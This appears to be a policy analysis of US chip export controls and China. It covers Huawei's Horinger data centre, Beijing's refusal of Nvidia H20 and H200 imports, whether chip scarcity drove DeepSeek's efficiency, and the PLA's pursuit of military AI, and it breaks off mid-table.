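Satellite images also provide evidence of the gap. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the three buildings in operation hold about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to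 match or slightly exceed Horinger. Nearly all of Horinger's chips are 910Cs, so the site probably depends a good deal on processors from Taiwan.

Chinese companies also own many American chips, so neither comparison measures China's total computing power. In 2024, they legally imported around a million chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a dataset of more than 500 machines, attributes about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance to the United States and 15% to China. This five-to-one lead is far smaller than Nvidia's advantage over Huawei. The dataset uses public information, so it may miss unannounced Chinese machines.

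The controls did not cause the whole gap. American companies spend several times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones do, and would probably be ahead without the controls. China also wastes some of its AI chips through poor management. Miller cites media reports that up to 80% of them may be idle, and suggests that the controls may have made this worse by signalling to state-owned firms that AI chips were important and worth buying for political reasons. He admits that the evidence for this is weak.

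It is also unclear how much the gap has held back Chinese AI. In July 2025, Miller judged that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, though they may have made it harder to serve those models to many users. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China does not need parity because it has enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000. On that view, a chip shortage would hurt the AI+ initiative, which needs computing power everywhere, sooner than it would hurt a single well-supplied laboratory. But the paper also projects that a single leading model will require millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, in which case a shortage would hurt a bid for AGI too.

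The effect of the controls depends on what China would have built without them. Miller thinks that SMIC would have bought its first EUV machine in 2019 and many more afterwards, and that it would now be second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. If so, the controls have slowed China's progress in the most advanced chips, even while Chinese toolmakers gained customers at the less advanced end of the industry. Miller may overestimate SMIC, since Chinese AI companies would have had less reason to order from it if they could freely buy Nvidia's best chips.

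Controls on chips help China's chip industry, but controls on chipmaking tools hurt it. Huawei and SMIC gain customers when Washington withholds Nvidia's chips, but they struggle to make enough chips for their customers when it also withholds ASML's machines. The United States imposed both kinds of control together in October 2022, so it is very hard to tell from the industry's totals how much effect each had.

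## What China did when US chip restrictions were loosened

The United States loosened its controls on Nvidia's chips twice in 2025, while its controls on chipmaking machines stayed in place. In July it agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. In December it agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. Easing the controls should have slowed China's push for its own chips if that push is mainly a reaction to them, but should have changed little if China is mainly pursuing its own goals. Chinese regulators themselves began keeping the Nvidia chips out.

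| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Companies lose their main legal source of Nvidia AI chips |
| July 2025 | Promises H20 licences | Summons Nvidia over alleged security flaws |
| August and September 2025 | Arranges to take 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China | Discourages H20 purchases, then tells companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip |
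| December 2025 and January 2026 | Permits H200 sales to approved buyers, in return for 25% | Requires approval for each purchase |
| July and August 2026 | Reports very few deliveries | Allows limited purchases, and the first sizeable deliveries arrive |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese use of data centres abroad | Threatens countermeasures, with about 600,000 H200s still waiting in Hong Kong |

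### The H20

The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 was leverage in a tariff dispute, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month. When Washington reversed the decision in July, Nvidia reportedly ordered another 300,000 from its manufacturer, TSMC, to meet Chinese demand.

On 31 July, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" that would let someone track an H20 or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that there were any. The suspicion had some basis, since members of Congress had proposed location tracking for exported chips. In August, officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and in September the CAC told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. Nvidia's H20 sales were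 only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025.

The easing was a poor test of how China responds to goodwill, because Washington did not present it as goodwill. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting and that it hardened the regulators' attitude. The H20 was also fairly easy to refuse because Huawei's 910C had several times its rated processing power, although the H20 had faster memory.

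### The H200

The H200 has more than six times the H20's rated processing power, so China gave up much more by refusing it. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the H200 has capabilities Chinese chips cannot yet match and is useful for training AI models. By May 2026, Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But each purchase also needed approval from China's state planning agency, and for months almost none went ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

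In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, possibly under 200,000 in total. The companies were to favour Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s over the next few weeks. The American licences allowed up to 100,000 per company, but Beijing wanted most of those chips to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them.

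By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Their combined rated processing power is about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects from Huawei's production in 2026, and more than seven times its estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

Actual sales were much smaller. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue reported in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

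Turning down so much computing power is credible evidence of Beijing's priorities because it required a sacrifice. A government making an all-out bid for AGI would probably have let the chips in and given them to its best laboratories. Beijing seems to have put the market for Chinese chips first. The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, however, because Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad.

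### What the companies wanted

Chinese AI companies wanted far more American chips than their government would let them have. Some H200s reached the mainland through intermediaries, and by the end of October 2026 sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip server. That was about three times the price a year earlier, when Washington still banned the H200. Growing demand for AI must explain part of the increase, but allowing American sales did not bring the price down because Beijing had become the main obstacle.

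The companies also ordered weaker chips that comply with the export controls. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards. 杨's *传字节、阿里、腾讯订购超300万张英伟达GPU，总价逾350亿美元* (2026) puts all Chinese orders at over 6 million, at least twice what Nvidia could make for the whole world in 2027. Nvidia warned partners that it might fill only 5 to 10% of orders. Buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need, so these figures exaggerate demand. Still, the companies placed the orders a year after Beijing told them to stop buying a similar product.

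Each AI company would rather let its competitors buy Huawei's chips first and discover the faults, just as each chipmaker preferred to let its competitors test Chinese tools. The government wants some company to buy early. Looser US restrictions therefore pulled companies and regulators in opposite directions, and a single figure for China's reaction, such as Richardson's k, would hide this split.

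### The tightening of November 2026

The United States never loosened its chip restrictions across the board. In June 2026, China's commerce ministry objected to a US move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). A much larger change came on 16 November, as President Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping.

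The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets the data centres abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance" across linked sites. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese customer would reach the threshold with roughly 760 of them, far fewer than it would need to train a leading model.

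Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies, which helps ByteDance. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. It makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad, but leaves in place the permission to sell H200s to China.

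American politics influenced the timing as much as anything China had done. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), another Reuters report, says the Commerce Department was under pressure after press reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. It adds that Trump often takes or threatens such action before meeting Xi. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that his administration was divided over chip sales. The department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

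The next day, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months to sell the chip to China, had resigned the week before. In Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), the company's new chair said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

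Beijing first responded with statements. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry promised "necessary steps" to protect China's interests. The commerce ministry asked Washington to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures only if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, the presidents met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two governments also had a trade truce to protect, due to expire on 10 January 2027. They discussed AI safety, but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports no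 breakthrough on chip controls.

The rule hurts Chinese AI companies more than Beijing's chip policy. Alibaba warned within days that it might lower its targets for computing power, but customers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia may turn to Huawei.

### Three explanations

Beijing may have restricted the imports because it had always meant to replace foreign chips, because it no longer trusted the United States to keep supplying chips, or because it was bargaining and expected Washington to tighten the restrictions again.

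| Explanation | Chips that Beijing should refuse | Effect of further US easing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance was always the aim | Those that Chinese chips can replace | Little |
| Trust does not return | Those that would make China dependent on continued US supply | Little at first, more after years of steady supply |
| Bargaining | Those whose refusal might win a concession | Large, if Washington offers what Beijing wants |

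The guidance of July 2026 fits the first explanation well. Beijing admitted some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and steered companies towards Chinese chips for inference. But by Huang's estimate, Nvidia had 95% of the Chinese market before its share fell to zero, and Beijing had tolerated that dominance for years. Beijing might have been waiting until Huawei had enough chips to sell. However, the American controls arrived in the same years that Huawei's chips improved, so the timing cannot show which of them changed Beijing's policy.

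Protecting Huawei's market is a simpler explanation than distrust for why Beijing turned away chips that were already in Hong Kong. Distrust explains why Beijing would not want companies to depend on Nvidia again, but it does not fully explain refusing those chips, because a delivered chip keeps working after a ban. When Chinese companies feared losing access to foreign memory and chipmaking machines, they bought as much as they could, and Beijing let them. Those imports helped Chinese chipmakers, whereas H200s compete with their products. Fear of a remote shutdown could also explain why Beijing treated H200s differently, but then it would be odd to let leading companies train their models on them at all.

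If Beijing was bargaining, its restrictions should have changed with the progress of the talks. The first sizeable deliveries did come between the presidential meetings of May and September 2026. But Beijing kept 600,000 chips waiting in the weeks before the November meeting, which could mean either that it was saving them for a deal or that it did not want them. Refusing to buy also gave it little leverage, since Nvidia doubled its revenue over the year with hardly any licensed sales to China. The expectation that the United States would tighten its rules again gave China a reason to buy quickly as well as a reason to abstain, and Chinese companies tried to buy quickly but the government held them back.

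Beijing's long-standing aim of self-reliance probably best explains which chips it let in, and distrust helps explain why it was willing to give up so much for that aim. The bargaining explanation adds least. The 17 February deadline may provide better evidence. If Chinese companies lose their rented chips abroad and Beijing still refuses H200s for training, protecting Chinese chipmakers must matter a great deal to it. If Beijing lets the H200s in, its earlier refusal depended partly on having an alternative abroad. But Beijing would face this choice only if Nvidia resumed shipments.

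### Why a lasting response weakens both simple positions

Suppose the reactive China of Richardson's equation, with a k of 0.5 and a g of 30, faces an American effort of 100 and settles at 80. American effort then rises to 120, and Chinese effort rises to 90. By then, factories, suppliers and officials' careers depend on the larger programme. This dependence does not raise Chinese effort further, but it preserves half of the 10 added units when American effort returns to 100. Chinese effort therefore falls only to 85, as if g had risen to 35. An analyst who studied only the easing would see Chinese effort fall by 5 when American effort fell by 20, and would estimate k at 0.25, half its true value.

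China's weak response to the H20 and H200 decisions is therefore poor evidence that it was never reacting to US controls. Chinese regulators did not tell companies to avoid Nvidia's AI chips when they could buy them freely, and part of what now looks like China's own drive may be a lasting effect of the controls. This weakens the claim that China would have done the same whatever the United States did, but it is equally a problem for critics who say that Washington provoked China and could calm it by stopping. If the controls created habits, factories and interests that outlast them, lifting the controls will not return China to where it was in 2018. Critics can still use the episode to argue against new restrictions, because the effects would be hard to undo.

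The easing was also too brief and too partial to show what a lasting change would do. Beijing summoned Nvidia only about two weeks after Washington promised H20 licences. The H200 opening lasted less than a year, and Washington never relaxed its controls on the machines China needs to make comparable chips. In the spiral model, a rival relaxes only once it believes the other side has changed, and Washington's actions in 2025 and 2026 gave Beijing little reason to believe that.

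## Whether chip scarcity made Chinese AI models more efficient

The US chip controls left Chinese AI companies with less computing power than they wanted, and many people think the shortage made their engineers better. On this account, American laboratories could improve a model by buying more chips, while Chinese laboratories had to find methods that needed fewer. The Diplomat (2025) suggests that without the controls, Chinese companies might have copied the enormous capital spending of American ones instead. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that the controls may even be speeding up China's AI progress. If that is right, the controls have increased what China gets from each chip, and Chinese companies would keep these methods even if the controls were lifted.

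The usual example is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading American models such as GPT-4o, and DeepSeek said training it cost less than $6 million.

### How DeepSeek saved computing power

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025), Nvidia slowed the links between chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was still close to the H100 in the arithmetic that AI needs.

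A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token (a word or part of a word). A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into small networks, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it took about 250 billion calculations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1, Meta's dense model with 405 billion parameters.

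DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. V3 compresses these results into a much shorter list of numbers, which takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, so the same chips can serve more users at once.

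The third saving came from doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory the numbers take up and can double the speed, but rounding errors may build up and spoil the training. DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups so that one extreme value would not distort the rest, moved running totals to higher precision at short intervals, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In trials on smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

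Finally, they reorganized the traffic between chips. V3's experts sit on different machines, so tokens constantly have to travel between them, which took about as long as the calculations. A schedule called DualPipe sends one batch of data while the chip works on another. Each token goes to eight experts, which could be on eight different machines, so the engineers limited each token to four machines and used the faster links inside each machine to carry it to the right experts. During training they also avoided tensor parallelism, which splits single calculations between chips and depends heavily on the links that Nvidia had slowed.

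### What the $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost in chip-hours. The main training took 2.664 million, an extension to longer texts 0.119 million and the final tuning 0.005 million, which makes 2.788 million in all, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

At $3 an hour the total would be $8.4 million, so chip-hours are a better basis for comparison than dollars.

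The $5.6 million figure covers only the official training run. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, and the rental price does not include researchers' salaries. Someone who followed the published method might train a similar model for about this much, but DeepSeek also had to pay to develop the method. The figure is therefore not comparable to an American laboratory's whole budget, though some newspapers compared the two.

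### Which methods the restricted chip explains

| Method | What it saved in V3 | Was it an answer to the H800's slow links? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | About 90% of the calculations per token, compared with Llama 3.1 | No |
| Compressed attention memory | About 86% of the stored data per token, compared with Llama 3.1 | No |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Half the memory and up to half the calculating time, where used | No |
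| DualPipe | Most of the time chips would spend waiting for data | Partly |
| Four-machine limit | Up to half the traffic between machines | Partly |
| No tensor parallelism in training | Traffic on the links inside each machine | Yes |

Any laboratory that pays for its own chips would want the methods that save the most. Only the avoidance of tensor parallelism is clearly a response to Nvidia's slowing of the links inside each machine. Zhao and colleagues present the four-machine limit as a design for the H800 too, but it reduces traffic between machines, not inside them. With H100s and the same network, the links inside each machine would have been faster, so the limit should have been at least as useful.

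However, the number of chips matters as well as their quality. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". This is the best documentary evidence that the controls held V3 back. Having an eighth of the chips it planned for would give a laboratory a strong reason to get more from each one, but so would a small budget, and the laboratory would choose much the same methods in either case.

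### Other reasons for the efficiency

DeepSeek had more chips than most Chinese start-ups. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, it was the only company outside China's technology giants with a reserve of 10,000 A100s, the leading Nvidia chip before the H100. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's success reinforces the case for export controls* points out that China could also import H800s until the controls took full effect in October 2023. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributes the chip supply to this gap in the rules, stockpiling and smuggling. The analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had access to 50,000 or more chips of the H100's generation.

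The start-up with the large chip reserve led the way in efficiency, ahead of those with the fewest chips, which suggests that scarcity by itself does not produce efficiency. Perhaps a shortage helps only when it is moderate, because engineers need spare chips to try out ideas that may fail.

Efficiency was also improving worldwide. DeepSeek's technical report cites Google's mixture-of-experts work from 2021, and Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training before V3. Google's researchers, who had no shortage of chips, invented the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, reports an Epoch AI estimate that 20% of algorithmic progress in language models since 2017 came from the transformer.

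Chip scarcity gave Chinese laboratories a reason to become more efficient, but Liang's own estimates suggest that it had not yet made them so by July 2024, 21 months after the first chip controls. He estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data, so they needed about four times as much for the same result.

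Talent explains some of DeepSeek's efficiency. Liang said the compressed attention memory began with a young researcher who had been studying how attention designs were evolving, and a team then spent months getting it to work. The investor Kai-Fu Lee credits habits from quantitative trading, in which engineers work to get more speed out of hardware, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026). High-Flyer's trading business had reason to value speed regardless of export controls. Lee also says that Nvidia's Jensen Huang once visited DeepSeek to ask its engineers about a data-transfer bottleneck.

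Price competition explains the efficiency of DeepSeek's rivals better than it explains DeepSeek's own. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered its V2 model at 1 yuan per million tokens, about one-seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba and others cut their prices in turn. Liang said DeepSeek had lowered its price because its costs had fallen, so its efficiency came before the price cuts. Its competitors had a strong commercial reason to economize, whatever Washington did. They also had less money than American companies. Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow who testified to Congress in April, noted that Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than Alibaba planned to invest over three years.

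Some Chinese laboratories have trained their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused several, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. Chan takes the accusations seriously but thinks distillation can improve a model only so much. It can raise a model's scores and save on data and research, which would make a cheap training run look more impressive than it was. But it cannot reduce the number of calculations V3 makes for each token or the memory it needs.

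DeepSeek also had its own reason to look for efficient designs. Liang said that copying Llama's design would have been reasonable for a company that wanted to sell applications, but DeepSeek wanted to build AGI and so had to find designs that gave "stronger model capability with limited resources". He has publicly complained about the chip bans, so he felt limited by them, but a company with the same ambition and no bans would also have studied model design.

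Leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, which Liang has not confirmed, contain the most direct support for the scarcity argument. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he says American companies have not developed the ability to cut costs because they do not have to. He was raising money, so he had reason to present a shortage as an advantage. He also told the investors that other Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than he did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

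Chan describes the Chinese push for efficiency as "largely out of necessity", which is probably too strong for DeepSeek. The export controls gave DeepSeek another reason to use methods it already wanted, and they determined some details of how it arranged the work on its chips.

### V4, Huawei's chips and the present gap

DeepSeek has continued to make its models more efficient. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion per token. With a text of a million tokens, it needs 27% of the calculations per token and 10% of the attention memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. V4-Pro drops V3's limit on how many machines a token can be sent to, which suggests that the limit was a compromise.

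Other Chinese companies now build efficient models too. Chan reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) has adopted one of DeepSeek's attention designs, while Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, developed its own and released a model that runs on 4-bit numbers. Because DeepSeek publishes its methods, a lab can build efficient models without having been short of chips itself.

The shortage has had a clearer effect on DeepSeek's choice of hardware. In September 2026 the company released versions of its software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. In December it published the code that runs V4.1 Flash, one of its newest models, on those chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The system already serves large numbers of users. With inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of an answer is 277 milliseconds, according to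 凤凰网. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027.

Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Huawei's chips were used to refine a DeepSeek model, but says Chinese chips still struggle with training in general. A company that could buy Nvidia's best chips would have little reason to do this work, but most of it makes DeepSeek's models run on another company's hardware rather than reducing the computing power they need.

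Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary a good deal. DeepSeek put the lag of its V4 model at three to six months, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put it at about eight. In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba seemed to have cut the American lead to weeks. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, gives a four-month lag for open-weight models and cites a later report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

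Others measure the gap in performance instead of time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year, and that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had topped a world ranking for coding agents. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

Two models can score within a few per cent of each other even when one is several months behind, because strong models all score close to 100% on the easier tests. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 scored 96% on a mathematics contest and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek chose the tests behind its own, smaller estimate, whereas CAISI settled on its tests before it saw the results. A reasonable overall estimate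 is therefore that Chinese models lag by around four to eight months, though they are closer in some areas and occasionally ahead.

V4 is moderately cheap for what it can do. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven tests. Across the seven tests, V4's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### Does efficiency replace computing power?

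DeepSeek used its efficiency gains to build a bigger model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used per token multiplied by the number of training tokens. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V4-Pro uses 49 billion and trained on 33 trillion, so it needed about three times as much compute, despite the improvements made in between.

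Better methods can make chips more valuable to everyone. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has 10 units of computing power, an American one has 100, and a new method doubles what each unit achieves. The Chinese laboratory can now do what used to take 20 units, and the American one can do what used to take 200. The ratio between them has not changed, but the difference has grown from 90 units to 180. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American laboratories can use them too.

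A more efficient method helps a laboratory with fewer chips narrow the gap only if the laboratory keeps the method to itself, or if extra computing power brings diminishing improvements. China may not need to narrow the gap for its AI+ initiative, where cheap models are often good enough, and efficient methods let it run many more models on the chips it has. Efficiency therefore substitutes for chips better there than in a contest to build the most capable model.

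But the initiative needs a great many chips, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued after DeepSeek's success that the controls could still slow the spread of AI through China's economy.

### What a sound test would compare

Comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI cannot show whether scarcity caused the efficiency, because the two differ in money, staff and aims as well as in access to chips. A better test would measure how much computing power each laboratory needs to reach the same score, and track that figure over time for Chinese start-ups and for start-ups elsewhere with similar budgets. Mistral, a French company, would be a good comparison because it also has far less money than the largest American companies but can buy any chip it can afford. If scarcity matters, the Chinese companies' efficiency should have improved faster than Mistral's after the controls began in October 2022. The test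 would be difficult to run because laboratories seldom publish all the computing power they use, and few had large language models before the controls.

The design of the models offers another test, because successive US rules left China with chips that had different weaknesses. The H800 had slow links between chips but nearly full processing power, while the later H20 had weak processing power but fast memory. If chip scarcity drove efficiency, labs that relied on H800s should have worked hardest at reducing communication between chips, and those that relied on H20s at reducing computation. If both groups made the same improvements as labs abroad, the restrictions probably contributed little to those improvements.

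The US rule of November 2026 may allow a cleaner comparison. Some Chinese companies train on rented chips abroad and could lose access to them after February 2027, while others depend mostly on chips at home. If scarcity makes companies more efficient, those that lose the most computing power should improve fastest at using what remains, though they might also just fall behind.

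## US pressure and China's military use of AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has to measure itself mainly against the United States, so American conduct should affect its use of AI more than it affects factory software. The PLA follows American weapons and methods closely, but American blacklists and chip controls seem to have changed where it buys technology more than what technology it wants.

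### Intelligentized warfare

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three stages: mechanization, which brought in modern machinery; informatization, which adds networks and data; and intelligentization, which adds AI. In "intelligentized warfare", AI sorts sensor data, proposes decisions and helps aim weapons. The PLA hopes to use AI to find weak points in an enemy's networks and strike them before the enemy can respond.

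The idea entered top-level policy in October 2017, when Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentization at the Party's national congress. The defence white paper of July 2019 described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon".

Chinese military writers looked to American models. In November 2014, the Pentagon announced what became the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to stay ahead of China and Russia with robots, autonomous systems and AI. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, the 2017 study of Chinese military thinking, found that officers were watching this strategy closely and worried that it would leave them a generation behind. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 then led to high-level seminars in the Chinese military, because it suggested that machines could do some of commanders' planning. Chinese writers took the phrase "algorithmic warfare" from Project Maven, a Pentagon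 programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, but they were already interested in military AI when Maven began in April 2017.

Since the Gulf War, Chinese strategists have held that new technology changes how wars are fought and that armies which adapt late will lose. On this view, the PLA would want AI as soon as it seemed to work, whichever country had it first. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) found that the PLA regarded the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a role model for AI. The PLA could therefore copy American methods out of fear, admiration or both.

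The war in Ukraine has also influenced Chinese military thinking. Cheung, McReynolds and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese military experts' writing from the first two years of the war with later work. The experts first treated drone swarms mostly as theory, and later as an urgent practical need. They still disagree about whether AI should be central to these systems or a supplement.

According to Probasco and colleagues, one reason the PLA wants AI is to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) connects this with Xi's purges, which have removed five of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Lim thinks Xi hopes that machines will make up for commanders he does not trust. Xi would have this problem even without US pressure.

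### Military-civil fusion

The PLA gets much of its AI from the civilian economy through military-civil fusion, a policy of lowering the barriers between civilian and military technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) dates the policy's forerunner to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007. Xi has put more emphasis on moving technology from private companies and universities to the armed forces. Beijing now uses the term less in public, but the policy's goals have not changed.

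Remler (2026) writes in *Red Lines* that practical friction slows technology transfer, but no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse a request from the Party. If so, any good Chinese AI company is a potential military supplier, and Washington has a reason to restrict it before it has sold the PLA anything. Washington put the first Chinese AI companies on the Entity List over Xinjiang, but it added Zhipu for military reasons. The same reasoning supports controls on the whole country, since the PLA can replace a listed supplier with an unlisted one.

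The supplier base is wide. McFaul and colleagues examined 338 organizations that had each won at least two military AI contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of those were founded after 2010. The vast majority of these newer suppliers were not under US sanctions. However, state-owned companies and research institutions still dominated the top of the list, and McFaul and colleagues are not sure that fusion policy brought the newcomers in. Companies also take military work for ordinary reasons, such as higher margins and subsidies.

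Fusion began well before the chip controls, so the controls did not cause it. But fusion makes Chinese civilian progress look threatening to Americans, and their response looks like containment to the Chinese. Xie Hui, a researcher at a Chinese foreign-policy institute, writes in *“中国AI威胁论”* (2026) that talk of a Chinese AI threat and restrictions on Chinese technology justify each other. He does not consider how far Beijing's fusion policy encourages American suspicion.

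### What the PLA is trying to buy

Purchasing records are the best public evidence of what the PLA is doing, as opposed to what its theorists write. CSET has produced three of the main studies of these records. A fourth, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), comes from WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms.

| Study | Records | Finding |
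|---|---|---|
| CSET | 343 AI contracts, from a sample of over 66,000 records from 2020 | AI accounted for about 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 notices of AI contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024 | 1,560 organizations won contracts, most of them small |
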